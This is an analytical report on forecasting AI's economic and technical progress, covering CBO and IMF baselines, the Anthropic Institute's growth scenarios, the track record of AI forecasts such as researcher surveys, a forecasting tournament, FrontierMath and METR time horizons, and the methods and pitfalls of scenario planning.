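In its February 2026 baseline, CBO expects the spread of generative AI to raise annual productivity growth by only about 0.1 percentage point. ChatGPT came out just three years before the forecast, so CBO's 25-year average of past productivity growth includes almost none of AI's effect, and analysts presumably had to add most of the boost separately.

The addition barely changes the overall path. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1% a year through 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036, because productivity growth slows. CBO expects AI to spread and productivity growth to slow over the same decade. Other forces can easily outweigh 0.1 points, but this would be a strange forecast from anyone who expected AI to be a major technology by 2031.

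Other lines of the forecast contain AI assumptions too, although the text of the slides never mentions AI. Unemployment returns to 4.2% by 2032, which leaves little room for lasting displacement of workers. Growth in business investment slows until 2029, but Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, expect data-centre investment to increase further as companies build the centres they have announced. They had more recent data, since they did most of their work in June 2026, whereas CBO's forecast reflects economic news only up to 3 December 2025.

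A rough estimate from CBO's totals suggests that its deficit projections depend little on the AI figure. The totals imply GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026 and $46 trillion in 2036, with revenue near 18% of GDP. If AI added nothing to productivity and growth were 0.1 percentage points lower every year from 2027, GDP would be 1% lower in 2036 and the government would collect about $0.4 trillion less over ten years, which is less than 2% of the deficits CBO projects.

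If AI raises annual GDP growth by 1 percentage point more than CBO expects, GDP would be about 10% higher in 2036 and revenue would be about $4 trillion higher over the decade. Federal debt would be about 100% of GDP in 2036, roughly where it is now, instead of the 120% CBO projects.

That calculation is too generous, because it holds interest rates and spending fixed. CBO already cites faster productivity growth as one reason to expect higher interest rates than in the past decade. Once the Treasury had refinanced its debt, an interest rate one percentage point higher would cost about $0.5 trillion a year, compared with about $0.9 trillion of extra revenue in 2036. Revenue would also rise less if the extra output went mainly to the owners of capital, because the government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls.

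CBO publishes a range around its forecast, with about a two-thirds chance that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the remaining third is split evenly, there is about a one-in-six chance of faster growth. But CBO doesn't say how much of that chance it attributes to AI, or what the budget would look like in such a case.

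### The IMF's AI scenarios

In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, treats AI as two separate shocks. She describes it for now as a boost to demand, felt mostly in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware. Later, it could raise productivity and add around half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. The Associated Press reports that IMF staff assumed in their October 2026 baseline that the boom in AI demand would moderate.

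Staff also simulated three departures from that baseline. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026) reports the results alongside an interview with Deniz Igan, who heads the IMF's work on the world economy.

If the benefits of AI are large, global total factor productivity rises by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five. World GDP is 0.6% above the baseline by 2029 and eventually almost 1% above it. Inflation stays mild because supply keeps up with demand.

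If Asian hardware makers can't keep up with orders, prices of technology products jump and the productivity gains come later. World GDP is then only 0.2% above the baseline by 2029. US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve has to raise its interest rate about 0.7 points more.

The bust begins when the expected productivity gains fail to appear and investors mark down technology companies. US shares fall by 20% and credit tightens. By 2028 world GDP is 1.1% below the baseline, with losses of 1.8% in the United States and 1.7% in the Asian economies that supply AI hardware.

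凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, instead reports that the bust would cut world growth by up to 1.3 points in 2028. The 1.1% refers to the level of output and the 1.3 points to one year's growth, so both figures can be right if GDP is slightly above the baseline in 2027 and then falls below it. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* charts the scenarios by their effect on the level of GDP, so 1.1% is probably the safer figure to quote. Subtracting 1.3 points from growth in every year after 2028 would badly overstate the damage.

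The IMF assigns no probabilities to the three scenarios. According to 凤凰网, IMF staff stressed that the bust was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was likelier. The omission matters because the bust lowers world GDP, relative to the baseline, by almost twice as much as the strong payoff raises it. If we ignore the one-year difference in dates, a planner who thought both equally likely should expect AI to lower world GDP relative to the baseline. To expect a gain, she would have to think the payoff at least 1.8 times as likely as the bust.

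Readers also can't easily tell how much AI growth the baseline already includes. Georgieva's figure of half a point a year would make the world economy about 5% larger after a decade, but the strong-payoff scenario adds only about 1% in the long run. The baseline may already include most of AI's expected effect, with the scenario adding a little more, or the two figures may come from unrelated estimates. In January, IMF staff estimated AI's medium-term contribution at 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Reporting AI's contribution to baseline growth separately in the outlook would settle the question.

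The IMF's list of triggers for a bust includes AI programs that run out of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks, but staff treat these severe dangers as reasons for investors to lose confidence. The document doesn't cover what such an attack would do to hospitals or power supplies, so planners would need another source for that.

### A model in which growth reaches 15%

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, consider much larger effects, for the United States only. In their model, a productivity gain depends on four numbers, which a reader can multiply by hand:

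gain in total factor productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work for which people use AI × gain on each task

Labour's share is 60%. The researchers estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The three scenarios start from these estimates and differ in their values for the start of 2030.

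| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
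| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

For the extreme case, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, close to the model's 13.4%. The 0.8 is the natural logarithm of 2.23, which represents a gain of 123%. GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity, mainly because companies invest heavily and the capital stock grows by 56%. The result therefore depends on how easily the economy can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues made capital much harder to expand, the GDP gain in the extreme case fell from 32% to 21%.

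In the extreme case, workers' total income is 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. A budget office that raised only its productivity forecast to match this scenario would overestimate payroll taxes and underestimate unemployment benefits.

The work comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. In *What will our economic future look like?*, the company says its own economics team built the model, and it invites readers to try their own inputs. Anthropic benefits if investors and governments believe that AI will transform the economy, although a forecast of mass unemployment among office workers is not good advertising. The paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the company's. Readers can address the conflict of interest by checking the inputs. One input, the share of work AI can affect today, comes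 from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and the researchers acknowledge that these records are a proxy for AI use in general.

The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The labels may still lead readers to treat the "substantial" case as a neutral middle. Its growth rate of 5.4% is higher than the 4.7% peak of the 1990s dot-com boom.

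The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model, which gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial case. This result reflects what people expect and isn't evidence of what will happen. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it.

The IMF's most optimistic scenario adds 0.6% to output by 2029, less than the 1.6% that the Anthropic Institute's most cautious scenario adds by 2030. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the IMF measures from a baseline that may already include some AI growth and covers the whole world, including countries that will adopt AI late. But the gap is large enough that a government using only the IMF's scenarios would not consider anything like transformative AI.

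CBO's two-thirds range is wide enough to include growth that follows the substantial scenario until 2030 and then falls to CBO's 1.8% a year. With inflation at 2%, growth before adjusting for inflation would average about 4.6% a year up to 2036. The same calculation for the extreme scenario gives more than 6%, well outside the range.

### The case for a cautious baseline

Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on US productivity growth so far appears small, and that most of the recent pickup in productivity began before generative AI spread. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

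This is good evidence against crediting AI with the recent pickup. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, because every scenario in the Anthropic Institute's paper also implies a small effect today. With AI involved in 1.4% of work, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.3% to 0.4%, which economists could easily miss in national data. Carollo and colleagues think large and persistent productivity effects are likely eventually, because AI is spreading widely, improving quickly and leading to further inventions. Their paper doesn't try to estimate the size of those effects.

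History gives more support to caution, because earlier technologies usually took much longer to spread than AI would in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, the share of US work done with AI would have to rise about 21-fold between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, from 1.4% to 30%. In the modest scenario, it would have to rise only threefold. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and only for some of their tasks.

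Bottlenecks are another reason to expect a smaller economy-wide gain from AI. Participants at an IMF workshop on AI pointed to electricity supply, data-centre capacity and the many tasks that require someone to be physically present, all of which can limit the gain even if the best models improve rapidly. Economists model this by treating tasks as complements, so speeding up one kind of work helps less and less while the other kinds stay slow.

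A simplified version of the Anthropic Institute's production function shows how strong the limit is. Suppose labour is the only input and AI makes a share s of all work free. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − s)² times its old level. If AI makes 12% of work free, output rises by 29%. After that, AI can raise output further only by taking over new tasks, not by getting better at the ones it already does.

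The limit that bottlenecks place on output rises steeply as AI takes over more work. Jobs that consist mainly of cognitive work make up about 62% of US employment. If AI made all that work free, output would be seven times as high, even with no improvement in physical work. Bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against permanent explosive growth from software alone, but a weaker one against a few decades of very fast growth. The growth rate would depend mainly on how quickly AI spread from one task to the next.

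Economists with small and large estimates of AI's productivity gains disagree mostly about how much work will be done with AI. Korinek and colleagues place Daron Acemoglu's estimate slightly below their modest scenario, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's near their substantial one. Moving from the modest scenario to the substantial one triples the share of work done with AI, from 4% to 12%, and raises the logarithmic gain on each task by half, from 0.30 to 0.45. Together, these changes make the productivity gain about 4.5 times as large. Evidence on how much work people will hand to AI would therefore help most in choosing between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

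In 2023, Goldman Sachs was already estimating that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek put the figure at 2.8 (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). CBO's estimate of 0.1 points is a fifteenth of the Goldman Sachs figure.

A budget office also has a practical reason to forecast low growth. If it forecasts a boom, legislators can commit the money before it arrives, as they could with the surplus that CBO projected in 2001. If it forecasts slow growth and a boom comes, the government gets a windfall. This argument is reasonable for revenue but not for jobs, because a labour ministry that planned on CBO's 4.2% unemployment rate would be unprepared for the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

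### The case for explosive growth

Some economists think even the extreme scenario leaves out the most important mechanism, which is that AI able to do research can improve AI, speeding up research again. The Anthropic Institute's researchers built almost none of this into their model. In the model, research raises the productivity of everything people do, but it doesn't automate more tasks, and physical experiments slow it down. Even in the extreme case, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The researchers call their innovation effects a likely lower bound, and write that the model cannot produce the accelerating growth that Korinek and others have found in separate work.

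The scenarios also leave out robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Other omissions would lower growth, including financial crises, catastrophic risks, and a fall in spending as displaced workers cut back. The extreme scenario is therefore neither an upper limit nor a worst case.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the group now expects explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios than before. It concedes that no single model can include every bottleneck, but warns that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks to bring growth down may be forcing the result they wanted. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to modellers who leave bottlenecks out. Neither side can settle the dispute by adjusting models, because it depends on facts nobody has yet observed, such as how much research AI will be able to do without people in 2030.

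GDP will also be slow to show which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios is under way. Almost all the difference between them appears after 2027, so an official who checks the 2026 baseline against growth a year from now will probably find it accurate in any of the scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are rising, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Forecasters can already measure the share of work done with AI, which should change well before GDP does.

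### Which kind of miss each outlook risks

CBO's published baseline accounts for a small benefit from AI. It gives no separate probability to a large benefit, or to the unemployment that might come with it, so CBO risks missing both. CBO could publish debt, revenue and unemployment projections for a case in which AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, and state how likely it considers that case. The evidence doesn't support raising the central forecast to 5% growth.

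The IMF's staff named an AI bust as a risk and estimated its size but gave it no probability. They treated the Middle East war the same way in January. If the surprise is on the upside, they may not have named it at all, because the best of their three scenarios is only a slightly better decade.

With jobs, the likelier problem is failure to act on warnings. At the October meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless", the Associated Press reports. She estimates that AI will eventually affect around 40% of the world's jobs by improving, downgrading or eliminating them. If large-scale displacement follows, the finance ministers who attended will have been warned.

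## Checking how forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasters have mostly been right that AI would keep improving, but wrong about how fast. Their errors look more like the IEA's solar power forecasts, which were too low year after year, than like forecasts made before recessions, almost all of which missed the downturn. The record is short because most AI forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived yet. It also comes mainly from academic surveys, forecasting contests and individual writers, since governments have published few AI forecasts precise enough to score.

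### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 a research project called AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 respondents together gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, whereas the 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060.

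The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24 in one year. Before that, the date had hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2061 for the 2016 survey and, in a preliminary analysis, 2059 for 2022. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and probably explains much of the shift. That counts somewhat against the 2022 forecast, because ChatGPT was a refinement of language models that researchers had been able to study for over two years.

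Different people answer each survey, so part of the change could come from who replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked some of the earlier respondents again. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could be due to chance. The 2023 result is less likely to be due to chance, since 1,714 people answered the question. The date seems to have moved earlier again in the next survey, because AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 answers as "sooner than we thought".

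The wording of the question matters even more than the year. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. These answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, treats the later date as also depending on economic deployment. But the question was about what machines could do, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues add that different phrasings can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

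Analysts also make choices that affect the published date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. An analyst could defensibly report either the average, 40%, or the median, 20%.

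The median date is probably not the most useful number for a government. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. A ministry that used only the median, 2047, in its baseline would have ignored that chance.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records in earlier contests) and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who were accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views about long-term risks.

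So far 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, and the last is an annual contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
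| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, a 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95 and an 8.6% forecast gets 0.84. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Forecasters had named this event three years ahead but had given it too low a probability.

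Each of the four outcomes favours the experts over the superforecasters by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to one, but that overstates the evidence. Faster progress in language models was behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The choice of questions favored the rule somewhat, because many concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

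### FrontierMath and open problems

Since then, AI's progress in mathematics has surprised forecasters most. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* labels the test as version 2, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same problems, but this difference could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

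Almost nobody forecast progress this fast. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most members of the expert panel he had joined. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. (These figures seem to be for the easier levels of the test.)

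Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated percentage points as equal amounts of progress, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

A better scale is the odds of solving a problem, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On Tier 4 the best model's odds rose from about 0.05 to about 41 in 14 months, between nine and ten doublings. If the odds had doubled every six weeks or so, the score would have been 18% after three months, 59% after seven and 91% after eleven. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores, 5% and 18%, would have expected only about 52% after eleven months. Much of the surprise may therefore have come from misreading a steep trend.

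Forecasts about unsolved mathematics did even worse. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

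A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. A forecaster who assumes that AI can now solve nearly anything in mathematics would be wrong about this test. But scores on Tier 4 also started close to 3%.

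### The newest panel forecasts

Todd's forecasts were for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Institute surveys every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 the Institute asked panellists about the "time horizon" measure from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

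When the survey opened on 20 April, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, so the record covered about 85% of the expected rise in 18 days. The jump partly reflects a delay in measurement, since Todd dates the three-hour mark to April and a model that good may have existed before many panellists answered.

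The panel's long-range forecasts are easy to misquote because the dates are conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2100. AGI here means an affordable commercial system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert gives a 50% chance that it does so by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. But the median expert gives only an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 at all. Including that uncertainty moves the date with a 50% chance to roughly 2057 and lowers the chance by 2039 to about 20% (0.8 × 0.25).

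The experts give more weight to a large effect on society. On average, they see a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the small boost from AI in CBO's baseline.

Another problem is that the Institute often asks panellists to predict what other panellists will conclude, and their answers are easy to mistake for probabilities of the outcomes themselves. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* describe a correction to the panel's first report, which had presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. The figure was the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose that scenario. It could be 23% even if every panellist were certain that progress would be moderate, as long as they each expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

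### Forecasts that came too early

Some of the best-known AI forecasts were much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His colleagues were more cautious as a group. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents to a survey published in 1973 expected something like human-level AI to take at least 50 years. They were right, since it hadn't arrived by 2023.

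Companies made similar mistakes about driverless cars. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, but they arrived years later than forecast and on a much smaller scale.

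*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades five prominent predictions and counts four as misses, all too optimistic. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

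A better test of an aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) reports that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they had published numbers that others could check. The scenario was also too cautious about revenue. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

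### Breaks in capability and breaks in effects

Forecasters have done better on AI's economic effects than on its abilities. Most of the people Todd compared expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Forecasts of use and revenue were between the two in accuracy. Panellists mostly expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the real figure at 5.7%. The Anthropic Institute's researchers used a different method and estimated 1.4% for mid-2026, so the panel's forecast may not have been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

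The cases of radiologists and driverless cars also show why the two kinds of forecast need separate numbers. A program can read a scan well long before a hospital can do without the doctor, who also talks to patients and takes legal responsibility. Officials who conclude from such cases that AI forecasts are always hype will underestimate what AI can do, while treating FrontierMath scores as a forecast of unemployment will probably lead them to expect job losses too soon.

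The panel has begun to consider AI's effects more directly. In a recent round, members forecast that rapid AI progress could bring benefits such as a 10-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That forecast depends on progress being rapid, so it isn't suitable as a planning baseline.

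### Could AI research by AI break the trend?

AI has improved fairly steadily at ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The researchers found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, but their results end in 2025, so they can't show whether the pace has changed since.

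Sudden jumps have been rare in other technologies too. In 2020 AI Impacts finished a study of nearly 40 historical trends, looking for advances worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases, including the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons. That is roughly one per thousand years of trend data. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of the trends that they suspected contained a jump.

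This base rate is a poor guide to AI. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every six months, a century of progress is 200 doublings, which no single advance could deliver. A break in AI progress would more likely be a lasting increase in its rate, and the count of ten excludes such changes.

AI might cause such an increase by doing AI research. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), with a range of 1.2 to 2.4. METR looked at one company and well-specified tasks, and Anthropic withheld from the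 public most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If research runs twice as fast, two years of progress take one year. Forecasters could account for that by redrawing the trend once, but they would have a much harder time if each advance sped up the next. Suppose each step makes research 50% faster but also makes the next step 30% harder. Each step then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87%, as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If the next step is 60% harder, each step takes 7% longer than the one before, and progress slows even though AI does more and more of the work. METR's estimate shows that research has become faster, but it doesn't show which of these cases applies.

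Lifland and colleagues think the acceleration will continue. Before METR's estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. All of them now expect AI to reach that point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. This is a large revision to base mainly on one uncertain estimate, but METR's estimate is also some of the most direct evidence available.

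Other forecasters had given such a speed-up a smaller but substantial chance. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. METR's central estimate is below the threefold pace in this question, but it compares Anthropic's pace with that of a more recent period, when progress was already faster.

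### How AI differs from wars and financial crises

Officials have had more public warning about AI than they had about the 2008 crisis. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers who follow US government technology that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The leaders of several AI companies have given dates only a few years away. If a discontinuity comes, it will be very hard to argue that nobody warned of it.

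Analysts can also measure much of what goes into AI, including computing power and investment. Sarma and colleagues think trends in these inputs help to predict progress, whereas nobody had comparable data on Vladimir Putin's intentions before he invaded Ukraine. But the tournament's participants could look up the growth in computing power, and they still gave low probabilities to what happened. Even with good data on inputs, there is a lot of doubt about what the resulting models will be able to do.

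IMF staff had career reasons to avoid alarming forecasts before 2008, whereas AI executives can attract investors with bold ones. Todd nevertheless found the executives' forecasts only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for what the executives expected within six would have done well. They would have done better than someone who ignored the forecasts because of the executives' financial interest, at least in this period. Todd has a stake in the comparison, since he argued early for short timelines.

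Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their text, although people checked it.

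The biggest problem in forecasting AI is the lack of a base rate, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament doesn't show whose long-range views to trust either, because participants' accuracy so far was almost uncorrelated with their views on existential risk.

The next group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which is almost no evidence.

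## Writing scenarios that change the forecast

Forecasters who have no base rate for an event can still describe how it might happen and what it would change. Governments often do this by writing scenarios, and several official sets on AI now exist. A good scenario makes planners consider an event they might never have thought of, but it is much less useful for judging how likely the event is. Organisations often publish dramatic scenarios alongside a forecast that doesn't account for them.

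### How scenario planning works

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might begin. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener started from a "surprise-free" projection, much like a modern baseline, and then described variations on it.

Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he writes that his team's first scenarios only combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. The team then looked for events that were already bound to happen, which Wack compared to the flood that comes downstream within days of heavy rain on the upper Ganges. His planners asked what each oil-exporting government wanted, and concluded that some already earned more than they could usefully spend and had little reason to keep raising output. Demand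 was still growing, so a sharp price rise looked very likely. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

Most exercises now use a simpler method, which consultants popularised in the 1990s:

1. Choose a decision and a date, such as a labour ministry's training budget for 2035.
2. List the forces that could affect it, and separate the nearly certain ones, such as the number of people reaching working age, from the uncertain ones.
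3. Pick the two uncertainties that matter most, for example how fast AI improves and how widely employers adopt it.
4. Cross them to make a grid of four futures.
5. Write an account of how the world gets from today to each one.
6. Test the current plan against all four, and list early signs that would show which is approaching.

The grid makes the four futures look equally likely, which they rarely are. Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast AI progress, and employers have a 70% chance of adopting AI widely if progress is fast but only 20% if it is slow. Fast progress with wide adoption then has a 21% chance, fast progress with narrow adoption 9%, slow progress with wide adoption 14%, and slow progress with narrow adoption 56%. A ministry that gave all four equal attention would spend as much time on the 9% case as on the 56% case. That may be sensible if the 9% case is dangerous and the ministry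 knows it is giving that case attention out of proportion to its probability.

People who use scenarios claim that managers who have thought through several futures pay attention to more possibilities and recognise a change sooner when it starts. They mostly don't claim to predict anything. Their claims about managers are plausible, and researchers have tested parts of them.

### What experiments have found

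The main danger is that a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the second event is a special case of the first.

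Philip Tetlock describes a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked political experts how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, before and after they worked through detailed scenarios. The futures did not overlap and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have summed to one, but after the exercise they summed to well over one. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities most, apparently because they saw something plausible in every story.

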